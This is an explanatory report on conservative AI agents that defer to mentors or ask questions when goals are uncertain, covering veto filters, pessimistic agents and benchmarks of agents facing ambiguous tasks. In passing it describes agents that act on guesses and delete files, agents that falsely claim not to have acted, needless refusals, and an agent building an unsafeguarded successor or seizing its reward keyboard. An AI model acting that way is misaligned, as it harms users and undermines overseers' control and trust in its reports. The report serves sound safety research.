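Averaging also requires a common scale, which the probability of H provides. But H is a yes-or-no event, so everything that counts as harm counts equally. In the example of the pot on the lit stove, the readings "leave the kitchen as it is" and "keep the house safe" might be equally likely. If any breach of the goal is harm, turning off the stove is certain to cause harm under the first reading and causes none under the second, so its average is 50 percent. If waiting has a 30 percent chance of starting a fire, its average is 15 percent, so the filter blocks the robot from turning off the stove. The designer can prevent this by reserving "harm" for disasters, much as Steel's approach did. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to people and call it a very difficult normative question.

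Small risks can also add up, as they did for the agent that pulled a fairly safe arm 25 times. If 100 answers each add 0.09 to the log-odds, they all pass at θ = 0.1, but together they could raise the chance of harm from 0.1 percent to 89 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate limit on the risk of the whole series compared with always staying silent. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers. This can also cause paralysis, because once the agent has used up the budget, the filter must withhold every further answer that adds any risk.

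The comparison is weakest when silence is dangerous. Suppose staying silent has a 30 percent chance of harm. An answer with a 29 percent chance passes, even if a better one would lower the risk to 1 percent, because the filter checks only the answer it receives. If no acceptable answer arrives, the system stays silent even if a 30 percent risk is intolerable, because silence has the same exemption that let the robot leave the stove on.

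Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their filter assumes withholding an answer is the conservative choice and leads to inaction. They say that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis of the threshold, and that a filter for actions needs a conservative default action or policy. If the filter on a surgical robot rejects every next step halfway through an operation, stopping may be fatal, so the designer has to decide in advance what the robot should do or who should take over.

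## A pessimistic agent that hands over to a mentor

In Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent itself decides when to hand over to a mentor. It judges each plan by its worst case, and lets the mentor choose the next action when the worst cases give it no reason to prefer any plan.

### Models that disagree about rewards

The agent is a reinforcement learner. After each action it receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible, giving later rewards less weight. Its set contains world models instead of translations of an old goal. Each model predicts the agent's observations and rewards.

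The veto works as before, because doubt about the goal takes the form of disagreement between models about rewards. In an example from the paper's appendix, a person types the agent's reward at a keyboard. One model predicts that the reward is whatever number is entered, and another predicts that it reflects how satisfied the operators are. The two models agree as long as the operators type honestly. If the agent seized the keyboard, it would earn full reward under the first model but little under the second, so the plan's worst case is poor. Unlike in Lavaland, this result doesn't depend on a choice of reference action, because all models score plans on the same scale and 0 is the lowest possible reward.

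At each step the agent does the following.

1. Rank the world models by their current probability, and take them from the top until their combined probability exceeds β.
2. Find the plan whose lowest expected reward under any of these models is highest. Call that lowest value Y.
3. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculate the value X of letting the mentor act.
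4. Hand over to the mentor if X is greater than Y plus a random positive number, or if Y = 0. Otherwise, follow the plan.

The β-rule handles near-copies better than the α-rule does in Bengio and colleagues' safety filter. In the example where the 30 percent theory is split into 100 versions, an agent with β = 0.95 would consult 84 of them. The agent always consults at least one model from any group whose combined probability is at least 1 − β. The drawback is that there is no limit on how many models it consults. If a million models are equally probable, the agent consults 950,001 of them.

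The two conditions in step 4 deal with different kinds of paralysis. Suppose actions A, B and C are irrevocable, and each earns 0.8 per step forever under two of three models and nothing under the other, with a different model giving nothing for each action. Waiting earns 0.1 per step under every model. Waiting forever then has the best worst case, so the agent keeps waiting. But if the mentor would choose A and earn 0.8 under the models the agent draws, X exceeds Y by 0.7. Cohen and Hutter suggest a random number between 0 and 2, which gives a 35 percent chance of handing over at that step.

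If waiting also earns nothing under one of the models, every plan has a worst case of 0. This is tied paralysis, and it is indicated by Y = 0. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition, and when it holds, the agent is certain to hand over to the mentor.

### An objector to every novelty

In the safety filter, a theory that was correct except about one untried action could block that action forever. Cohen and Hutter use such theories to make their agent safe. Let μ be the true world model and E any event that has never happened. Another model, μ_E, is identical to μ until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. We can call μ_E the objector to E.

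If the objector is in the agent's set, any plan whose next action causes E has a worst case of 0. The agent prefers any plan with a worst case above 0, and if there is none, it hands over to the mentor under the zero condition. A plan that causes E later can still have a positive worst case, because the agent collects some reward first. But the agent plans again at every step, so it makes the same comparison just before E.

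The designer doesn't need to describe E, or even to have thought of it. The set of possible models only has to include the objector. Cohen and Hutter admit every world model that a program can compute within certain limits of time and memory, so the set contains an objector to every event that a program can recognise within related limits.

Their theorem states that the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

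1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the probability the agent assigns to the true model before seeing any data, and c_E is the objector's initial probability divided by w(μ), so c_E · w(μ) is the objector's initial probability.

| Objector's initial probability | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 | β = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | no guarantee | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 0.9 |

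The 0.9 in the first row comes from a limit on the objector's chance of leaving the set before E happens. With β = 0.999, the models outside the set have a combined probability below 0.001, so an objector that starts at 0.01 can leave only if its probability falls to a tenth of its starting value. Until E happens, the objector and the true model make the same predictions, so their probabilities rise and fall together. By the share-price argument in the last section, the true model has at most a 10 percent chance of ever falling to a tenth of its initial probability.

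Cohen and Hutter point out that the designer can make w(μ) quite large by letting the mentor act for a while first and treating the agent's beliefs at that point as its starting beliefs. But this doesn't change c_E, because no observation before E can distinguish the objector from the true model. Suppose each extra bit in a model's program halves its initial probability, and describing E takes ten extra bits. Then c_E is about 0.001, and even an agent that has ruled out every other model needs β = 0.9999 for a guarantee of about 90 percent.

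The probabilities of all the models also add up to 1, so fewer than 1,000 objectors can start with a probability above 0.001. With β = 0.999, the theorem therefore covers only the events that have one of those objectors. Raising β protects against more events but also blocks more harmless novelties, because a pot of gold has an objector too and the theorem applies to it exactly as it does to lava.

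The mentor can remove these vetoes by example. Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards always exceed some small positive number. If the mentor causes E and the next reward is above zero, the agent rules out the objector. The second expert in the cart experiment removed the veto on the yellow block in a similar way.

### As good as the mentor, eventually

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the expected future reward of the agent's own plan is in the limit at least as high as the mentor's. They also prove that the probability of the agent handing over to the mentor tends to zero. Both results assume that the agent's sets of models include the true world and the mentor's true policy.

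Neither result establishes how long this takes. According to Cohen and Hutter, limits on total regret are impossible in fully general environments, because they can contain traps that no later action can undo. The method is also far too slow to run except with very simple sets of models. In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act. He wasn't sure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to be safe.

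The agent can do better than its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only 1/2. For any β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. For more complicated worlds, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain, and that a 99 percent pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns.

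*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness in the theorem's performance measure, which compares the agent with a mentor who starts from whatever situation the agent has reached. If the agent has already ruined everything, the mentor can't do any better from there, and the agent counts as successful.

### No mentor, or a mentor who has to guess

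Without a mentor, the zero condition can detect tied paralysis but not resolve it. When every action's worst case is 0, the formal definition breaks the tie arbitrarily, so the agent might take any action, including one that causes a catastrophe. A designer could make it stop instead, but then a robot that found a pot on a lit stove would again leave the stove burning.

Plaut and colleagues use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show that an agent needs some help or an extra assumption. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. If it tries either action, it may be stuck with low reward forever, and if it tries neither, it may miss the high reward.

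A mentor who knows the answer solves this problem, but one who has never faced the choice can only guess. If the guess is wrong, the agent has still done as well as its mentor, and the safety theorem still holds because it exempts actions the mentor chooses. The guarantees therefore don't make up for competence the mentor lacks.

The mentor does have an easier job than a supervisor who must catch the agent's mistakes. As Cohen and Hutter note, a person may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, and yet be most unlikely to carry it out. This is reassuring in familiar surroundings. After a large shift, a habit that used to be safe may be the dangerous action, and the mentor may have no more idea than the agent of how the old goal applies. (Asking what the goal meant is a separate remedy from asking for an action.)

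The agent can also hand over a situation that the mentor would never have created. The coin example is a mild case. Suppose an observer watches the choices, and E is the moment when the observer becomes 99 percent sure that the coin is biased. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but with the agent it happens with probability 1. Yet by the safety theorem, for β close enough to 1, the agent probably won't be the one to cause it. These two results together imply that the agent's many heads usually bring the observer close to 99 percent, and then one of the mentor's own fair tosses causes E.

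### Acting only as far as the hypotheses agree

An imitator avoids some of these problems because it never tries to outdo the mentor. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator whose hypotheses are about how a demonstrator behaves. It uses the α-rule to select the leading hypotheses, then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to the demonstrator choosing it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

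Suppose one hypothesis gives the demonstrator a 0.7 probability of going left and 0.3 of going right, and another gives 0.5 to each. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. If one hypothesis gave left a probability of 1 and the other gave right a probability of 1, the imitator would always ask. Disagreement that would stop an agent from acting under the unanimity rule only makes this one ask more often. As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator is to take it.

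Cohen and colleagues tried this on a simulated travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only three eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, and it asked for help on about 4 percent of those.

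The theoretical limit on queries is very much weaker. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, then

expected sum of θ_t³ over all steps ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of available actions and w is the initial probability of the true hypothesis. For the travel agency, with α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equally probable hypotheses, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The formula also limits the cubes of the probabilities and not the number of queries, which can grow forever. If θ_t were 1/√t, for example, the sum of the cubes would stay below 3, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

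α has to be well below w for the true hypothesis to stay among the leading ones with high probability, so the limit grows at least with the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better limit is possible. They add that w can rise quickly during a period in which the demonstrator makes every choice, if what happens in that period contradicts many hypotheses at once.

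michaelcohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a forum post in which Cohen presented this result, drew an objection from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He imagined N hypotheses, of which only one is correct, and N decisions. On every decision, all the hypotheses but one recommend the same action, and the remaining one predicts that this action would be catastrophic. On one decision the lone dissenter is correct, and on all the others it is wrong. The agent can't tell these cases apart, so it has to ask every time. The number of queries is then about N, or 1/w if the hypotheses are equally probable, whereas learning theorists usually hope for something closer to the logarithm of 1/w.

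Cohen agreed that the dependence could be no better than this in the worst case, but he thought that case unrealistic. He argued that an ordinary observation, such as a paragraph of text, would contradict at least half of the wrong hypotheses, so the number of queries would at first grow only logarithmically. Christiano replied that the dangerous hypotheses are those that match the demonstrator almost all the time and go wrong at one critical moment. If the correct hypothesis takes 100 more bits to describe than they do, about 2¹⁰⁰ of them could be more probable than the correct one, and a linear dependence would be unworkable. The travel agency example can't settle this dispute, because all its hypotheses made ordinary errors that soon showed up in the data.

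Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a rule that replaces the veto with a margin. Suppose there are two actions, and harmful hypotheses have a combined initial probability of at most ε. The agent acts only if the hypotheses favouring one action outweigh those favouring the other by more than ε. Removing every harmful hypothesis then couldn't change the result, and a single hypothesis with little weight no longer forces a query by favouring the other action. Christiano accepted that this dealt with the number of queries when people behave predictably, provided that ε isn't vastly larger than the probability of the correct hypothesis. He thought there was a significant chance that ε was at least 2¹⁰⁰ times as large.

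### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues use distance instead of disagreement to decide when to ask. Their agent represents each state as a point with n coordinates. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent takes it only if the mentor has demonstrated the same action in a nearby state. Otherwise, it asks and does what the mentor would do. This method assumes that taking the mentor's action for one state in a different state causes at most L units of harm per unit of distance between the two states.

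They avoid the weakness they found in earlier work by running the comparison from the start. The agent's total reward over T steps is set against what the mentor would have earned by making every choice. An agent that ends up in Hell when the mentor would have reached Heaven therefore does very badly. Under standard learning assumptions, both the shortfall and the number of queries grow at most in proportion to

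T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from logarithmic factors. Both therefore shrink towards zero per step, even though some mistakes are irreversible. The agent never needs to observe a reward, because it learns only from the mentor's actions. That makes the method more suitable for the coffee robot than the one by Liaw and Plaut, which needed to see the payoff after each action.

If we ignore constants, the formula gives about 32,000 queries in a million steps with one coordinate and about 530,000 with ten. To halve the share of steps on which it asks, the agent must run for 16 times as many steps with one coordinate and about 4 million times as many with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this rate is slow and suggest that an initial set of demonstrations could improve it.

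The agent must also measure distances perfectly, but the CoinRun experiments showed how easily a detector can miss a change that matters for the goal. Plaut and colleagues leave learning without a mentor to future work. One idea is for the agent to learn from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, as people become more careful about food after an illness.

### A large imagined loss

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect to the pessimistic agent's without taking a minimum. Their agent maximises average reward over all its world models. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its models also allow for a reward of −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. After many good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the best average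 reward the agent can expect falls to −1 or below.

If a situation has probability p of leading to −L forever, the average is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2 percent is enough to bring in the mentor. The imagined loss works like a veto when its probability is at least that high, but has little effect when its probability is much lower.

The safety guarantee depends on K(E), the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event E. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes E before a mentor has. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this guarantee holds with certainty and doesn't depend on the probability of the true world model.

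Ebtekar and Cohen also limit how often the agent hands over for safety. The expected number of such steps is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts reward for each step of delay. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.01, the limit is about 460,000 steps. If w(μ) were only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it would rise to about 7 million, which is nothing like the 2¹⁰⁰ queries that worried Christiano. But the difficulty partly returns through L. Protection against an event that takes 100 bits to describe requires L to be at least 2¹⁰⁰ times a constant, and the limit on handovers grows in proportion to L.

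The agent also hands over at random so that it can learn what the mentors know. On all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, it can then expect almost as much future reward as under its best mentor, or more. This comparison again starts from the agent's current situation. The chance of starting a random handover at step t is t^(−1/3), and later handovers last longer. With γ = 0.99, these schedules imply the following.

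| Step | Chance of starting a handover | Length in steps | Share of steps with a mentor in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 percent | 230 | 70 percent |
| 1 billion | 0.1 percent | 345 | 26 percent |
| 1 trillion | 0.01 percent | 461 | 4 percent |

So the mentors' share does tend to zero, but after a million steps they would still be doing most of the work.

Ebtekar and Cohen discuss several limitations. No computer could run the agent exactly as they define it, though they suggest neural networks might approximate it. The agent can't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so it may never achieve a result that takes more skill than any mentor has. They also say researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe when they inherit situations that other policies created, which is the problem in the coin example. Before a mentor takes over, the agent might also build a successor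 without the same safeguard. The mentor could then shut down the original agent and still have no control over the successor.

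## Asking which interpretation was meant

A mentor who takes over makes the whole decision. Often, though, the agent needs only one fact from them, such as whether it may get the carpet dirty, and can plan the rest itself. Each answer can remove a veto, so the agent has to work out which vetoes are worth asking about.

### Three plans and four unknowns

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that knows the layout of a building and the effects of its own actions, but not which of those effects its user would mind. Each feature the robot could change is free, locked or unknown. The robot treats unknown features as locked, so it may follow a plan only if it knows that every feature the plan changes is free.

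This is the unanimity rule, where each possible list of forbidden features is one interpretation. Standing still always satisfies it, because standing still changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues also require the robot to reach its goal, and at first there may be no plan that meets both requirements.

Suppose the robot must switch off a light and has three plans. The user permits changes to the carpet, the door and the plant with probability 0.7 each, and changes to the vase with probability 0.2, all independently.

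| Plan | Features it changes | Chance that the user permits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carpet, door | 0.49 |
| 2 | Carpet, plant | 0.49 |
| 3 | Vase | 0.20 |

The chance that the user permits the carpet and at least one of the door and the plant is 0.7 · 0.91 = 0.637. The chance that she permits at least one plan is therefore 1 − 0.363 · 0.8, or about 0.71. The robot is stuck even though she would probably permit one of its plans.

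### Choosing the next question

The robot can stop asking when it knows that every feature in some plan is free, or that every plan contains a locked feature. In the house example, if the user answers "no" about the carpet and the vase, the robot knows that no plan is safe, whatever she thinks about the door and the plant. It then tells her that it can't do the task safely, and she can decide whether to change the task.

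The carpet and the vase form what Zhang and colleagues call an irreducible infeasible set, a term from linear programming. If the user forbids everything in the set and permits everything else, the robot has no allowed plan, but permitting any one member would give it one. The only other such set is the door, the plant and the vase. The robot has a safe plan once the user has said "yes" to at least one member of each set. It has a proof that no safe plan exists once the user has said "no" to at least one member of each plan.

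It doesn't know in advance which of these it will reach, so the simpler of the paper's two main rules gives each feature credit for both:

score = P(yes) · share of blocking sets containing it + P(no) · share of plans containing it.

| Feature | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.7 · 1/2 + 0.3 · 2/3 | 0.55 |
| Vase | 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 1/3 | 0.47 |
| Door or plant | 0.7 · 1/2 + 0.3 · 1/3 | 0.45 |

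The robot asks about the carpet first. If the answer is no, only plan 3 is left, and the robot asks about the vase to find out whether that plan is allowed. If the answer is yes, it asks about the door, the plant and the vase in turn until it gets another yes. This takes 2.27 questions on average, which is the minimum for these probabilities. Starting with the door would take at least 2.57, because a "no" about the door eliminates only one plan.

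The rule does less well when a safe plan is unlikely. In an example from the paper, two plans share a feature that the user permits with probability 0.9, but each plan also needs its own feature, which the user permits with probability 0.1. The rule starts with the shared feature and needs 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the unlikely features takes 2.09, because two refusals usually end the search. The paper's second rule also estimates how likely a safe plan is, and it finds this better order.

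Zhang and colleagues list the blocking sets by taking every set that contains exactly one feature from each plan, which works in the house but not always. Suppose the first of three plans changes the carpet and door, the second changes the door and plant, and the third changes the carpet and plant. Forbidding any two of these features blocks all three plans, yet no set contains exactly one feature from each plan. The list is then empty, so the robot would conclude that it already had a safe plan and stop asking too early. It would do no damage, because it would find no safe plan when it tried to compute one. In their largest experiment, the researchers avoid stopping too early by checking directly for a safe plan after each answer.

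### Finding a plan takes less than finding the goal

Zhang and colleagues tested their rules on simulated grids with randomly placed carpets, where the user might or might not allow the robot to dirty each carpet. With 10 to 14 carpets, both rules needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, roughly two or three on average. With 14 carpets, the best strategy took about 41 seconds to compute each question, far longer than either rule. On a larger grid with 40 carpets, the averages were still below ten questions.

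Learning exactly what the user permits would take many more questions. The robot needs log₂ n yes-or-no questions, each splitting the remaining set evenly, to identify one of n equally likely interpretations. With 40 carpets there are 2⁴⁰ interpretations, about a trillion, so it needs 40 questions. The house has 16 interpretations with unequal probabilities, and identifying the right one would take at least 3.37 questions on average, even if the robot chose them perfectly. If the house also had ten ornaments that no plan touches, each as likely to be forbidden as not, identifying the interpretation would take ten more questions, while finding a plan would still take 2.27.

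The same is true of actions A, B and C from the first table of this report, where u₂ was the only interpretation that vetoed A. The agent can ask whether the user meant u₂. If the answer is no, A is permissible, and if it is yes, B is. Either answer lets the agent act, even though a "no" leaves it unsure whether the user meant u₁ or u₃. So the agent only has to ask about interpretations that veto a useful plan.

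The figure of log₂ n also depends on users being able to answer hard questions. A user can say whether the robot may move a box, but probably not whether her goal is among 500 listed reward functions.

### When the robot may interrupt only once

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), assumes that a robot already has a safe plan, though perhaps a slow one. The robot can ask the user only one question, about at most k features. The researchers write that asking about every unknown feature would be "unbearably tedious".

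The robot first discards irrelevant features. A feature is relevant only if the robot's best plan would change it under some set of answers, so the robot never asks about a box in a corner that no good route passes. From the relevant features, the robot picks the question with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the safe route is worth 2, a route over the carpet 10 and a route through the door 8, and the robot may ask about one feature. If it asks about the door and the user would have allowed only the carpet, it loses 8. If it asks about the carpet and she would have allowed only the door, it loses 6, so it asks about the carpet. If the carpet route also required moving the plant, permission to change one feature wouldn't be enough to take that route, and the robot would ask about the door instead.

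Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,500 simulated layouts with ten carpets. It found the question with the smallest maximum regret in every case they could check by exhaustive search. A simpler greedy method often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few features. Choosing the question carefully helped most when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features, and hardly at all when it could ask about nearly all of them.

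### Agents that guess

Language-model agents face a similar choice when they receive ambiguous instructions. "Clean up my Gmail" might mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. Each pair has a clear task that the agent should do and a version changed in one respect so that the agent should refuse or ask. The changes cover eight reasons to refuse or ask, including ambiguity, missing details, contradictory requirements and broken tools. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

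On average, the agents completed 80.6 percent of the clear tasks and held back on 59.1 percent of the tasks where they should have. In about 20 percent of the runs on that second group, they went ahead without comment. In another 3 percent they acted and then claimed they hadn't, and in 18 percent they left out the crucial action but neither refused nor asked. Ambiguous tasks were harder than average. Averaged across models, agents that had completed the clear version of an ambiguous task failed to hold back on the ambiguous version 52 percent of the time.

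An agent that fails a clear task may have tried and not finished, rather than held back. But we can use other statistics that Liu and colleagues report to calculate how often an agent needlessly refused or asked, which averages about 14 percent of clear tasks. The table shows figures for seven of the models, in percent.

| Model | Clear tasks completed | Held back when it should | Held back needlessly (calculated) | Ambiguous pairs with both tasks right |
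|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 6 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 19 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4 | 61.1 | 9 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9 | 67.8 | 21 | 50 |
| GLM-5 | 82.5 | 61.8 | 14 | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 5 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 82.1 | 44.2 | 15 | 19 |

The last column is based on about 30 pairs, which each model attempted once, so small differences mean little. The tests date from May 2026 and don't cover models released since.

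*JUST DO IT!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) studied nine older models that operate a desktop computer. In one of its 30 ambiguous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often pick one by its name without reading it and end up deleting every file. Across the ambiguous tasks, the models set out to act on a guess 74.0 percent of the time and completed the action 42.6 percent of the time. Some of the gap is due to incompetence. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, intended to go ahead in 76.6 percent of these tasks and managed it in 16.6 percent.

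Those rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour. The benchmark also has no clear tasks for comparison, so it can't detect an agent that is too cautious. (The script task has a remedy that doesn't involve the user at all. Reading both files is harmless under either interpretation, and may show which one she meant.)

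### Too much action or too much caution

Results on both benchmarks suggest that agents act too readily. Liu and colleagues also measured how readily each model acts, separately from how well it distinguishes the two kinds of task. All 17 models leaned towards acting, although for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 the lean was too small to distinguish from zero. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had seen it, so failing to notice problems was not the main cause.

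A user might still notice needless refusals and questions more often than failures to hold back. Half of the benchmark's tasks call for holding back, but suppose that only 50 in every 1,000 everyday tasks do. At the average rates above, an agent would fail to hold back on about 20 of those 50 and would needlessly refuse or ask on about 137 of the other 950. Whether that is too cautious depends on how much worse it is to delete a mailbox than to ask an unnecessary question.

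None of these agents runs a formal unanimity rule. Their willingness to act comes from training and instructions, so the results don't measure how often a real veto would paralyse an agent. The results do show that current agents mostly make the error that a veto is meant to prevent.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that incentives encourage agents to guess rather than ask. Many benchmarks check only the final result, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that verified it. An agent that stops to ask may run out of steps. Companies that measure completion rates create the same pressure.

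One proposed check runs outside the model and is closer to a veto. It blocks an action if required information is missing, if the agent can't confirm something the action depends on, or if nobody has authorised it. When information is missing, the agent has to ask for that specific item. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, the check blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions. The system remained usable in 75 to 92 percent of the scenarios where the agent had authorisation, so even this limited veto interfered with some legitimate work.

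Instructions to be careful also help, but they have a similar drawback. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash to check each request and never guess, the share of pairs it got right rose from 40.1 to 62.9 percent, but it needlessly held back about twice as often. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, became too cautious.

Telling a model to ask for clarification doesn't ensure that it asks well. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and separately rewards the model for asking only when a query is ambiguous. A fairly small model trained this way did better than larger ones on three sets of questions. The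 tasks involved answering questions rather than taking actions, so a wrong guess did no lasting damage.

### When the answer is missing or wrong

A question removes a veto only if somebody answers it. The robot that finds a pot on a lit stove in an empty kitchen can ask whether to turn the stove off, but both vetoes remain until someone replies. The benchmark of Liu and colleagues counts a clarifying question as a success and ends there, so it doesn't test how an agent uses an answer or what it does if none comes.

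Even a short conversation can help. If the user in the house answers two questions and then leaves, the robot has a safe plan with probability 0.55 and a proof that none exists with probability 0.24. With the remaining probability of 0.21, it has neither. The designer could have the robot ask all its questions before the user leaves, but it can ask only about features in its current world model, and a later model may include others.

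The user must also understand the question. Zhang and colleagues assume that she and the robot share a list of features, which is reasonable for carpets and boxes. A programmer who has never heard of nuclei can't say whether carbon-14 counts as carbon until somebody explains the difference. Even then, she may be making a new decision rather than reporting an old intention, and the way the agent explains the choice could influence her. Liampas's experiments couldn't test for these problems because a program answered the questions.

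Misunderstandings do the most harm where permission was unlikely. Suppose the user says yes to everything she would permit, but also, by mistake, to 10 percent of what she would forbid. The chance that she would really forbid the action is then 4 percent after a "yes" on the carpet and 29 percent after a "yes" on the vase. The vase figure is higher because she was less likely to permit that action, so a larger share of yeses are mistakes. The robot treats both answers as certain and drops both vetoes. A designer could have it ask again before touching the vase, but that adds more questions.

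Users also get tired of questions and may say yes without reading them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if all boxes are known to have the same status, the robot should ask about only one. In their basic model, the robot learns nothing about one carpet from an answer about another, so it may ask more questions than a sensible person would.

An agent can spare the user a question by stating its assumption and going ahead. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that write research reports, classifies this separately from asking a question and from showing no awareness of the ambiguity. This is reasonable for a report, because a reader who sees a wrong assumption can ask for another version. If the request were "clean up my Gmail", it would be reasonable for archiving the messages but not for permanently deleting them.
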